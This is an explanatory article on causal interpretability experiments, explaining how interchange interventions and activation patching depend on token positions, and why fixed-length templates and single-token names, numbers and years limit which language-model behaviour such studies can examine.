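# Fixed token positions and single-token words in causal interpretability experiments

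## What does it mean to tie a variable to a token position?

Causal interpretability researchers explain how a trained neural network works by changing parts of its internal state and observing what happens to the output. They often start with a human-written algorithm, such as the carrying rule for adding two numbers, and test whether a language model solves the task the same way. To do this, they have to name a place in the network for each quantity in the algorithm. Part of that place is a position in the text, which the model processes as a sequence of small units called tokens. For example, the carry might be located at the second number. Most experiments make the position easy to name by using template sentences of equal length in which each name or number is exactly one token, but this limits what the experiments can show.

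### Tokens, layers and positions

The units are tokens, which are words or parts of words that the model treats as single items. A fixed procedure, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens before the model processes it, and different models come with different tokenizers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, note that Llama-3.1 makes a multi-digit number one token, while Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 give every digit a token of its own. The prompt "17+25=" therefore comes out differently (leaving aside any marker for the start of the text):

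| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 17 | + | 25 | = | | |
| Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 | 1 | 7 | + | 2 | 5 | = |

These models are all transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and update that vector layer by layer. *ReFT* (2024), a paper on adapting models by editing such vectors, describes this process as a series of lists. The first list holds one vector for each of the n tokens, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one. The vector at a given position, updated from layer to layer, is called that position's residual stream. The vectors can be pictured as a grid with a column for each token position and a row for each layer, with the first layer at the bottom. The model predicts the next token from the top cell of the last column.

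Much of the computation in a layer stays inside one column, and attention moves information between columns. An attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer) computes a query vector at position t, and a key and a value vector at t and every earlier position. The match between the query and each key sets the weight on the corresponding value. The head sums the weighted values, applies a linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream at t. An earlier position can affect a later one through its key or its value. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) treats these two routes and the query at t as separate connections.

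Information in these models flows only from left to right, so some positions cannot hold a given variable. In "17+25=", the column of "17" cannot depend on the 25. The carry depends on both the 7 and the 5, so it cannot exist before the column where the second number is complete.

### Causal models and interchange interventions

In this literature, a causal model is an algorithm stated as a set of variables and a rule that computes each variable from others. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that adds three single-digit numbers x, y and z. One way to do this is to add x and y, then add z. As a causal model, this procedure has three variables besides its inputs: S₁ = x + y, w = z, and the output S₂ = S₁ + w. The network could produce correct sums without working this way, for example by adding y and z first or by having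 memorised all thousand answers.

An interchange intervention tests the inner steps using two inputs, a base and a source. On the causal model, the researcher computes S₁ for the source (4, 5, 6), which is 9, then runs the base (1, 2, 3) with S₁ forced to 9. The output becomes 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. On the network, the researcher picks a location that might hold x + y, saves the vector there during the source run, and replaces the base's vector with it during the base run. The later layers then compute the output from the altered state. An output of 12 is evidence that the vector at this location behaves as S₁ does.

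An output of 12 doesn't settle which algorithm the network uses. If the network adds y and z first and the chosen location holds that sum, the swap gives 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. Changing the source to (4, 5, 9) separates the two hypotheses, since the output would still be 12 under the first but 15 under the second. The experiment can only distinguish algorithms that predict different outputs for the chosen input pairs.

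Researchers therefore run many pairs and report the share that come out as predicted, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a set D of base and source pairs (b, s), a causal model H with variable X, and a network N:

IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ₍b,s₎ 1[ N(b, with the aligned part taken from s) = H(b, with X taken from s) ]

The bracket equals 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Mueller and colleagues first discard pairs in which the network answers the base or the source incorrectly, so their score covers only inputs the network answers correctly.

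Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that this criterion uses nothing from the causal model except its output under the intervention. Two algorithms that give the same outputs on every pair in D therefore get the same score, even if their inner steps differ. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) make a similar point in *PLOT*, their paper on a method for speeding up the search for locations. They say that a high IIA supports the match on the pairs evaluated but does not establish that the network as a whole implements the algorithm.

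### Swapping part of a vector

Swapping an entire vector is often too crude, because one residual-stream vector holds many quantities. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this problem and a way around it on a network small enough to check by hand. In the causal model for the task, logical "and", V₁ copies the first input, V₂ copies the second, and V₃ is true if both are true. The network has two hidden numbers, h₁ and h₂, and outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden number mixes the two inputs.

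With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, the hidden vectors are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). Taking V₁ from the source makes the causal model output "true". Taking h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false". The test fails even though the hidden layer encodes the first input, because the input lies along a direction that no single hidden number captures.

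The remedy is to swap along a chosen direction, or several:

h ← h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

R is a matrix with r rows, each of unit length and perpendicular to the others. Multiplying a vector by R gives its r coordinates in the subspace that those rows span. The formula subtracts the base's coordinates from the source's, uses Rᵀ to turn the difference back into a full-length vector, and adds that to the base vector. The result has the source's value inside the subspace and the base's value in all directions perpendicular to it. If r equals the full dimension of the vector, the formula replaces the whole base vector with the source vector. In the small network, R is the single row (0.94, 0.34). The source's coordinate is 1 and the base's is 0, so the formula adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base vector, which gives (0.60, 1.28). The output is 0.08, which is above zero, as the causal model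 predicts.

Nobody can work out R by hand in a real model, so distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, learns it while keeping the network's weights frozen. For each training pair, DAS performs the swap with the current R, compares the network's output with the causal model's, and adjusts R by gradient descent to bring the two closer. The researcher still chooses the layer, the position and the number of dimensions r.

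In an experiment on BERT, an older language model, Geiger and colleagues searched only the marker at the start of the input, which the classifier uses to produce its answer, because a rotation covering all the tokens would have been too large. At layer 9, they found a subspace that reached an IIA of 100% for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a second rotation split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts that held the identities of the two words, so the variable's name was misleading despite the perfect score.

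### The position function

An alignment here consists of a layer, a position and a subspace. *ReFT* defines an intervention in nearly the same form, as a function to apply, a set of positions and a layer.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, show that the variable found at a token position can change within a single layer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and ran DAS at the last token. The offset ("six") reaches that token at layer 15. Just before the second half of layer 18, a subspace there carries the starting month ("August") with an IIA above 95%. Just after it, the IIA for the starting month is about 80 points lower, and the last token carries the resulting month instead.

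In the triple, layer 18 and the matrix R are the same for every input, but position 3 holds whatever token happens to be third. A careful statement of an alignment therefore needs a position function π(x), which gives the variable's position in each input x. The swap uses this function twice, first to take the source's vector from position π(source) and then to write into the base at position π(base).

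In the simplest case π is constant, so both positions are the same number for every pair in the dataset. The formal theory more or less assumes this. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines an alignment as a division of the network's internal variables into groups, one for each variable of the causal model, plus functions that translate each group's values into values of its variable. The division is the same for all inputs. But Mueller and colleagues warn that alignments "will not be static, even in the simplest cases". Their example is a multiple-choice question, where the position of the correct option's token depends on the length of the question.

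Counting from the end partly solves the problem of prompts that differ in length. The last token has a different number in a long prompt than in a short one, but π(x) = "last" picks it out in both. This is one reason so many experiments use the last token. Feucht and colleagues could use offsets from "one" to "twenty-four" regardless of how many tokens each takes.

Other rules select a token by its role in the sentence. A role such as "second mention of the subject" can fall at different numerical positions in different sentences, and the well-known dataset on indirect objects uses five such roles. A role can also cover a span of neighbouring tokens. Haklay and colleagues label "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another as the subject, and treat each as one position. A search can also determine the rule. Mueller and colleagues try a few hand-picked positions and keep the best at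 each layer, and Muratore and Mathis mention earlier work in which a second network searches across positions.

### One carry from start to finish

*MIB* combines these ideas in an addition example, where the base is "17+25=" and the source is "30+47=". The causal model splits each number into tens and ones. Its carry variable is 1 when the ones digits add up to ten or more, and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer is the remainder when the ones sum is divided by ten, and the part before it is the sum of the carry and the two tens digits.

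For the base, 7 + 5 = 12, so the carry is 1, the last digit is 2, and the leading part is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which gives 42. For the source, 0 + 7 = 7, so the carry is 0. Forcing the base's carry to 0 changes only the leading part, which becomes 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, so the causal model outputs 32.

Suppose the network is Llama-3.1 and the hypothesis places the carry at the second number, in some layer l and some subspace R. The researcher runs "30+47=" and saves the vector at layer l in column 3, the column of "47". Then they run "17+25=" up to layer l and apply the subspace formula in column 3, the column of "25". The layers above l then run, and attention moves the altered information from column 3 to column 4, where the model produces its answer.

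If that answer is 32, the pair counts as a success. An output of 42 means the swap had no effect on the answer. An output of 64 would suggest the subspace carried the second number, since 17 + 47 = 64, and 77 would suggest it carried the finished sum.

The baseline for this task in *MIB* is about 25%, the score of an intervention that does nothing. Half of the pairs are random, and on about half of those the swap should not change the answer. On all the other pairs, it should. Muratore and Mathis measured a similar score, 26%, for a random subspace.

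The carry is also only a hypothesis about the network, and researchers have so far found at best weak signs of it. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to features that repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, with the two inputs combined at the last token. A network that adds this way may never store a separate carry, at the second number or anywhere else.

### What a constant position asks of the inputs

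Position 3 means "the second number" throughout a dataset only if every prompt has the same number of tokens before the second number, and that number is always a single token. Haklay and colleagues use the term "full alignment" for datasets in which all examples have the same number of tokens and each position has the same meaning in all of them. Alignment depends on both the text and the tokenizer. For example, "17+25=" and "7+25=" line up in Llama-3.1 but not in Gemma-2, where the third token is "+" in the first prompt and "2" in the second.

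When the condition fails, the swap still runs, but it copies a vector from one kind of token into another and produces a low IIA. The researcher then cannot tell whether the variable is absent from the network or represented at another token position.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing inputs that satisfy the condition or by altering inputs until they do. In the 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues used sentences in which an empty token fills the place of every missing adjective, adverb or negation, so that all examples match token by token. Both methods rely on text selected or reshaped to suit the measurement. It remains unclear how much ordinary language this leaves out, and whether a variable found at position 3 exists in the same form in sentences that don't meet the condition.

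## Why do templates fix the length and use one-token words?

Researchers line up their test sentences because four steps of a typical experiment refer to tokens by number: copying a state from one input into another, averaging states across many inputs, summing importance scores across many inputs, and reading the answer from one output score. When the sentences don't line up, each step fails differently, and some of the failures can be mistaken for real results.

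### The indirect-object dataset

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The first clause names two people. The second clause names one of them again, the subject, who gives something to the other, the indirect object. The correct continuation is the indirect object, here "Mary". GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. Wang and colleagues propose a three-step algorithm for the task: find all the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

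The sentences come from 15 templates. Wang and colleagues filled the name slots from a list of 100 English first names, and the place and object slots from a hand-made list of 20 common words. They used each template in two orders, one with the subject first in the opening clause and one with the indirect object first. Every filler word is a single token. In their appendix, they explain that this keeps the sequences aligned when they compute average activations, where an activation is any value the network computes on the way to its output. This reason concerns only the averaging step, but the same rule also protects the other three steps.

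### A patch that lands on a comma

Take the example sentence as the base. With "When" as token 1, the second "John" is token 10. Suppose the source has a different first name, one that the tokenizer cuts into two pieces. Everything after that name moves one place to the right:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
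| Base | When | Mary | and | John | went | to | the | store | , | **John** | gave | a | drink | to | |
| Source | When | (piece 1) | (piece 2) | and | John | went | to | the | store | **,** | John | gave | a | drink | to |

A patch at position 10 now copies the comma's state into the position of the second "John". The two sentences differ only in the indirect object, and in both the second "John" marks the name to rule out, so a correctly aligned patch should leave the answer as "Mary". But the comma comes before the second "John", so its state cannot carry the information that "John" occurs twice. After the misaligned patch, the network has less information for ruling out "John", and its preference for "Mary" should shrink. A researcher who assumes that position 10 holds the same word in both sentences would then wrongly conclude that the second "John" carries information about the indirect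 object. The last token is also misaligned, since position 14 is "to" in the base and "drink" in the source.

How badly a wrong patch misleads also depends on the measure. Most of these studies use the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the network gives to each possible next token, and the logit difference here is the indirect object's score minus the subject's. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for an interpretability software library, works with eight sentences in four pairs. The two sentences of a pair have opposite answers. Measured by the source's answer, the average logit difference (LD) is +3.55 on the source and −3.55 on the base. The tutorial rescales the effect of a patch as follows:

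effect = (LD_patched − LD_base) / (LD_source − LD_base)

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the source's behaviour. If a patch only destroys the information about the names, so that both become equally likely, the logit difference is 0 and the effect is 3.55 / 7.10 = 0.5, which looks like half a success. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn more generally that a patch that damages the network indiscriminately also lowers the logit of the wrong answer, which the base run favoured, and so raises the logit difference.

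The tutorial's code uses one position index for both runs and for all eight sentences. It patches each of the 12 layers at each of 15 positions (including the start marker), averages the effects over the eight sentences, and labels the columns with the words of the first sentence. In the grid, the effect appears at the second mention of the subject in the early layers and moves to the last token around layers 7 and 8. This pattern is only readable because the eleventh column, counting the start marker, holds the second mention of the subject in every sentence.

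### Averages over many sentences

To test a proposed circuit, Wang and colleagues knocked out everything outside it and measured how well the circuit performed alone. They treated each attention head at each token position as a separate unit. The simplest knockout sets a head's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may depend on the head's usual average. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference sentences.

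The reference sentences use the same templates as the original sentences but with three unrelated names, for example Gary and Nora in the first clause and Naomi in the second. Averaging over a set of sentences removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. One name always occurs twice in the original sentences, so averaging over them would keep the information that a name is repeated, which the knockout should remove. Averaging over the reference sentences removes that information but keeps the information that a name stands at a given position, because this is constant in both sets.

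For a head h at position t, and n reference sentences x₁ to xₙ from template T, the replacement value is:

ā(h, t, T) = (1/n) · Σᵢ a(h, t, xᵢ)

The sum uses the same t for every sentence, so averaging across templates would mix very different tokens. Position 10 is the second mention of the subject in "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave…", a full stop in the version that begins "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE].", and the place in "When [B] and [A] got a [OBJECT] at the [PLACE]…". Inserting an average over all three would remove grammatical information along with the names, and a head could then seem essential to the task only because that grammatical information was missing. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged within one template at a time. Even within a template, the average would mix different tokens if the place took one token in some sentences and two in others.

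A researcher could instead sort the sentences by layout and average within each layout, but there would soon be too few sentences in each. A template with three names, a place and an object has five slots, so if each filler could take one or two tokens, there would be 2⁵ = 32 layouts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports that Wang and colleagues used about seven reference sentences per template. When Miller and colleagues enlarged the set, the circuit's faithfulness (how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour) rose steadily.

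### Roles in place of numbers

The circuit itself can't refer to position 10, because the second mention of the subject is token 10 in some templates and 11 or 12 in others. The two orders of names cause a further problem, since position 2 in "After [B] and [A] went…" holds the subject in one version and the indirect object in the other. Wang and colleagues state their circuit over five roles: the indirect object (IO), the first mention of the subject (S1), the token after it (S1+1), the second mention (S2), and the last token (END). Most of the heads they found fall into five groups:

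| Heads | Active at | Attend to | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | S1+1 | S1 | Copy information about the subject to the next token |
| Duplicate Token | S2 | S1 | Signal that this name has occurred before |
| Induction | S2 | S1+1 | Produce the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | END | S2 | Steer the Name Movers away from the subject |
| Name Mover | END | IO | Copy the remaining name to the output |

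One more group writes against the correct name, and another takes over when the Name Movers are missing. Together, the groups contain 26 heads, which at their stated token positions make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. On their own, these heads recover 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56.

One experiment supports identifying token positions by role rather than by absolute index. Wang and colleagues patched in the output of the S-Inhibition heads from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2. The logit difference was 3.57 with the patch and 3.56 without it. The absolute index therefore had almost no effect, although the heads do use some information about S1's position.

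In what Haklay and colleagues call partial alignment, every sentence contains certain roles, but their positions may vary. In full alignment, the positions match too, usually because all the sentences come from a single template, as in a well-known dataset of prompts about years. In the indirect-object study, the circuit requires only partial alignment across the 15 templates, but the averages require full alignment within each template. This is because the knockout also covers heads at words such as "store" and "gave", which have no role in the circuit and no label.

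A circuit's faithfulness can differ between sentences with the same roles. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit was systematically more faithful when the subject came before the indirect object in the opening clause than when it came after, a difference that is hidden by averaging over both orders.

### Adding up scores across examples

Automatic methods for finding circuits give each connection between two components a score for its importance. One of them, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of a patch without running it. It takes the change in the first component's activation between the two inputs and multiplies it by the gradient, the rate at which the output measure M changes with the input to the second component:

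score ≈ (a_source − a_base) · ∇M

The subtraction already assumes that the source and the base match at this position. The researcher then averages the scores over many examples to get a stable ranking; Haklay and colleagues used 500 for the year prompts. This ranking can distinguish positions only if each position means the same thing in every example.

Suppose a connection matters only at S2, where it scores 1 in every sentence, and S2 is token 10 in half of the sentences and token 11 in the other half. Its average score is then 0.5 at each of those positions. A connection that scores 0.6 at the same position in every sentence ranks higher, although it matters less in each one. Leaving position out of the score avoids this dilution, but then researchers can't tell from the score where in the sentence the connection matters.

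### One answer, one logit

After the last token, the network gives a logit to every token in its vocabulary. If the answer is one token, its logit measures the network's support for it. For a sentence about John and Mary in the TransformerLens tutorial, GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a logit of 18.09 and "John" 15.35, a difference of 2.74. The ratio of the two probabilities depends only on that difference. Here the ratio is e^2.74, or about 15, which matches the probabilities of 70.07% and 4.54%.

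Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference between the two names more than the alternatives. It isolates the model's choice between the names by canceling out components that raise both equally, such as those that predict a name without favoring either one. It is also close to a linear function of the residual stream, so researchers can measure each component's contribution separately. Probabilities are less convenient because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

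A two-token answer has no single logit. The first token's logit may apply to several names that begin with that token, and the second token's relevant logit can be computed only after the first token is added to the input.

Sentence length matters in this step only because it determines where the last token is. If the code reads the answer from position 14, all the sentences have to end there. The tutorial suggests left padding as a simple alternative, which puts empty tokens in front of the shorter prompts so that they all end at the same position. This lines up the last tokens, but earlier ones may still be misaligned. In "John gave the bag to" the name is fifth from the end, and in "John gave a bottle of milk to" it is seventh. In the earlier example, left padding would fix the patch at the second "John", because the two sentences are identical from "and" onwards. The mismatch would move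 to the opening words, where "Mary" would line up with the second piece of the longer name.

### The case for the restrictions

Researchers fix the length and use one-token words largely for convenience, but also to control what differs between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patch can only reveal the difference between two inputs. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching finds the components that handle the person but misses those that would produce a country in either case. Researchers can therefore choose what to look for by choosing the pair of prompts. Changing "John and Mary … John" to "John and Mary … Mary" alters both the indirect object's name and its position. Changing it to "Mary and John … Mary" alters only the name, since the indirect object comes second in both. A name with more tokens would also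 change the prompt's length, and the effects would be hard to separate.

Researchers can corrupt a prompt without finding a second one of equal length by adding random (Gaussian) noise to the vectors of the key tokens as they enter the network. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with replacing the key tokens with similar ones of the same length, for which they had to assemble 145 matched pairs of factual prompts. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16 for factual recall, but the peak hardly stood out with matched replacements. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

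On the indirect-object task, noise also made one of the heads that detect repeated names look harmful, although earlier evidence shows that the head helps. Under noise, the head largely lost its usual attention from S2 back to S1. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into states it never enters on real text, and they recommend matched replacements. They don't go as far as calling the noise results illusory, but this is still fairly good evidence that an equal-length partner prompt is worth constructing.

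Uniform sentences also keep the algorithm well defined. In the indirect-object templates exactly one name occurs twice, so the three steps always leave one answer, and a failed prediction counts against the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues also tried passages in which an extra sentence repeated the indirect object, so that both names were repeated. Removing every repeated name then leaves no answer, so the algorithm gives no prediction to test. GPT-2 small preferred the subject in 23.4% of these passages, compared with 0.7% of the standard sentences.

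Even for these tidy sentences, the account is incomplete. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, which should affect both alike if the circuit contains everything that matters. For some sets of heads, the circuit and the model then differed by as much as 3.09 in logit difference, out of an original 3.56. It makes sense to start with tidy sentences when even they leave this much unexplained.

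A template that fixes one position in advance for every pair also prevents a researcher from inflating the score by choosing the best position for each pair. Suppose a patch at an irrelevant position matches the causal model's prediction in 25% of pairs. A researcher who tried three such positions for each pair and kept the best would score 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, if the three outcomes were independent, even though no variable had been found.

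Wang and colleagues knocked out heads at all positions except those named in the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ignored the named positions and knocked out heads everywhere outside the circuit's list, faithfulness was consistently lower. When they kept the positions but cut individual connections instead of whole heads, median faithfulness rose well above 100%. They conclude that a circuit stated with token positions should be tested at those positions, but that for many of the other choices no method is clearly correct.

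The last advantage is that aligned sentences save computation. A sweep over 12 layers and 15 positions takes 180 patches, and with aligned sentences each patch is one operation on the whole batch. Computation is still a concern in recent work. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted inputs, patches only every fifth layer and the second-to-last layer to reduce it.

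Fixing the length and using one-token words does not show that a result holds beyond the sentences tested, as Heimersheim and Nanda say explicitly. They advise using narrow contrasts while exploring, then a wide range of prompts that changes every variable in the hypothesised circuit. But sentence length is not a variable in the three-step algorithm, so a researcher can follow this advice fully without ever changing the length.

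### What each step requires

The four steps need less than a full template with one-token words provides:

| Step | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Copying a state from source to base | A label for the role in both sentences, plus a rule for choosing a token if the word has several |
| Averaging states over sentences | The same layout within each averaged group, or a label for every token |
| Summing importance scores by position | The same layout in all examples, or a label for every token |
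| Reading the answer from one logit | A one-token answer, or at least a distinctive first token |

Constant length is necessary only when the code applies one index to a whole batch, or when unlabelled tokens enter an average or a sum. One-token words are the easiest way to get it, but any words with matching token counts work. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models interpret drug names, pairs each real name with three variants that contain made-up material. It keeps a set only if the token counts of both the names and the full prompts match across all four versions. The names can be several tokens long. After a further filter for a measurable effect, 168 sets remain.

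Prompts can differ in length if they share section markers that can be used to align them. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), prompt lengths vary because sums of money and periods of time take different numbers of tokens. The prompts have marked sections, such as a task and a constraint, and the method matches the markers and interpolates between them. If a section runs from token 20 to token 30 in one prompt and from 20 to 35 in the other, token 24 in the first corresponds to token 26 in the second. Paired tokens reliably come from the same section but may play different roles in it, so the method is better suited to copying activations between broad regions than to supporting claims about a single word.

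Researchers can also force the lengths to match. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), which studies models trained to reason before they answer, standardises the closing phrases of each segment, then pads the shorter segments with empty tokens. The padding can change the model's predicted answer, so the study discards samples whose logit difference exceeds 5 in either direction after alignment. The final dataset therefore depends partly on how the padding affects the model.

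Other studies leave out inputs whose token count changes. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* corrupts its inputs by replacing words, misspelling them, dropping them or adding distractors. Dropping words and adding distractors change the number of tokens, so the patching experiments omit both. They also omit any replacement or misspelling that the tokenizer splits into a different number of tokens than the original word.

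## Which names, numbers and answers does the one-token rule leave out?

When researchers keep only single-token words, the tokenizer determines which part of a task they study. The divide between single-token and longer words rarely matches a distinction in the task. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes 1700 as one token and 1732 as two, although both are years, and another model's tokenizer splits them differently.

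### The years that GPT-2 splits in two

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduced the dataset of year prompts that later circuit studies have reused. Every prompt follows the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". For example, any two-digit number above 32 correctly continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The nouns come from a pool of 120 words for things that can have a duration, which the researchers found with FrameNet, a database of English word meanings.

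Most datasets in this field require single tokens, but this one excludes years that are single tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a large body of text. Frequent strings therefore become one token, and rarer ones stay in pieces. Multiples of 100 and twentieth-century years are frequent enough to be single tokens, while most earlier years split into two pairs of digits. The prompt supplies "17" and the model has to add the last two digits. In ordinary text, GPT-2 never receives "17" followed by "00", because its tokenizer always turns 1700 into one token. A low score for "00" would then reflect the tokenizer rather than the model's ability to compare years.

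Hanna and colleagues therefore removed every single-token year. They also dropped the first and last remaining year of each century as start years, so that each prompt has at least one right and one wrong ending. If the start year is 1799, no two-digit ending is later, and if it is 1701, the only earlier ending is "00", which is unusable. The source inputs still use "01" in place of the start year's last two digits, which makes nearly every ending correct.

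This leaves 768 of the 900 years from 1000 to 1899. (Hanna and colleagues also describe the centuries as 11 to 17, but those would allow at most 679 start years, so the count must cover the wider range.) The round hundreds and the two edge years of each century account for only 27 of the 132 missing years. The other 105 are presumably single tokens too.

GPT-2 small does well on these prompts, and its top choice was correct in every case. Hanna and colleagues subtract the total probability of all other endings from that of the later endings, and the difference averages 81.7%. At the last position, a few attention heads attend to the token holding the last two digits of the start year. Four late MLPs, blocks that process each column separately, then raise the scores of larger numbers. When only this circuit received the real prompt and the rest of the network received the "01" version, the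 model kept about 89% of its performance.

The first step of this circuit needs a token that holds the last two digits, and 1945, a single token, has none. So GPT-2 can't process the years it reads most often in exactly this way. The model does produce single-token years sensibly. When Hanna and colleagues removed the final "17" from the prompts, at least 89% of the probability went to valid continuations, which include whole four-digit years. But the circuit describes only the prompts that keep the "17". Tokenization also complicates testing how far the circuit carries over to other wordings. In one test with number sequences, the researchers had to vary the step between numbers to avoid landing on 1700.

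### The same prompts in Llama-3

The template works for GPT-2 because the tokenizer cuts most of these years in the middle. Other models cut them elsewhere:

| Year | GPT-2 | Llama-3 | Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1700 | 170, 0 | 1, 7, 0, 0 |
| 1732 | 17, 32 | 173, 2 | 1, 7, 3, 2 |

Haklay and colleagues ran the year prompts on GPT-2 small, which scored 100%, and Llama-3-8B, which scored 0.0%. They left Llama-3 out of this task. Llama-3's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so its training data presumably never had a two-digit token followed by another two-digit token. After "to the year 17", the model generated white space and gave the true answer a low probability.

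The larger model scores low because the prompt ends at a point where Llama-3's tokenizer never splits text. The model very likely can compare numbers, since a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, adds two-digit numbers correctly 96% of the time in the MIB benchmark.

Changing where the prompt ends would change the task. A prompt for Llama-3 could read "from the year 1732 to the year 173", and the model would only have to find a digit above 2. If the prompt ended in "174" instead, any digit would be correct. Both prompts already give the decade, and choosing it is most of the task in GPT-2's version. A prompt for Gemma-2 could stop after any digit, but a complete answer might then take several tokens. A circuit found in one of these models would therefore perform a somewhat different task from a circuit found in another, even though all the prompts are about wars and years.

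### What a benchmark for several models can keep

The MIB benchmark covers four models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and GPT-2 small, so for its indirect-object task Mueller and colleagues kept only first names that are one token in all four. They checked each name in the phrase "I am [name]", because these tokenizers usually treat the space before a word as part of the token, and a name can be one token after a space and two without it. This left 166 common English first names. They did not require places and objects to pass this check, and the places include the two-word "car dealership".

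MIB also has a private test set, meant to show whether a result generalises, with names and objects that do not appear in the public training and test data. Those names passed the same one-token check, so a method can do well on unseen names without being tested on any that take two tokens.

The arithmetic task uses only one- and two-digit numbers, so that sums stay below 200 and fit into one token in Llama-3.1 and GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues also kept only subtractions with a positive result, to avoid a separate minus sign where possible, which is probably why the training set has 17,400 subtractions but 34,400 additions. They left Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 out of the arithmetic circuit tests because both split numbers into digits. GPT-2 small has suitable tokens but gets none of the additions and only 10% of the subtractions right. All of the benchmark's results on arithmetic circuits therefore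 come from Llama-3.1.

The other half of the benchmark, which looks for causal variables, does include Gemma-2. There the best alignment for the carry reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 44% in Gemma-2 and 65% in Llama-3.1, compared with about 25% for doing nothing. This comparison can't show whether the digit tokens cause the gap, because Gemma-2 is also smaller and adds correctly only 65% of the time.

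Multiple-choice questions get around the rule because any answer can be given as a single letter. MIB uses this format for questions about object colours and school science. However, the model must also match answers to letters, which is a separate skill. When Mueller and colleagues replaced A to D with random letters such as E, Z, F and L, Qwen-2.5's accuracy on the colour questions fell from 100% to 52% and Gemma-2's from 100% to 70%. These figures seem to come from only 50 questions each, but the drops are large.

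The filter also applies to other kinds of words. For a task about gender bias in pronouns, Haklay and colleagues used 32 single-token professions, such as "nurse" and "lawyer".

### How many first names pass

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, counted how many first names would pass such a filter. They took 497,583 different first names from Florida's voter register and ran them through the tokenizers of 12 language models:

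| Condition | Names | Share of all names |
|---|---|---|
| One token in at least one tokenizer | 23,095 | 4.6% |
| One token in Aya, the most generous | 20,020 | 4.0% |
| One token in DeepSeek, the strictest | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| One token in all 12 | 4,052 | 0.8% |

These shares count each spelling once, whether it belongs to a single voter or, like "Mary", to many, so the share of people whose names pass must be much higher. The shares of spellings would be lower if the count included compound names such as "Mary Ann" and more of the names used elsewhere in the world, but it covers only names written as one word in a Florida register.

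The names that pass are mostly common ones, as expected with byte-pair encoding. Nayeem and Rafiei fitted a statistical model that predicts whether a name is one token in any of the 12 tokenizers. A one-standard-deviation increase in the log of a name's frequency multiplied the odds by 2.94, and a one-standard-deviation increase in its length roughly halved them.

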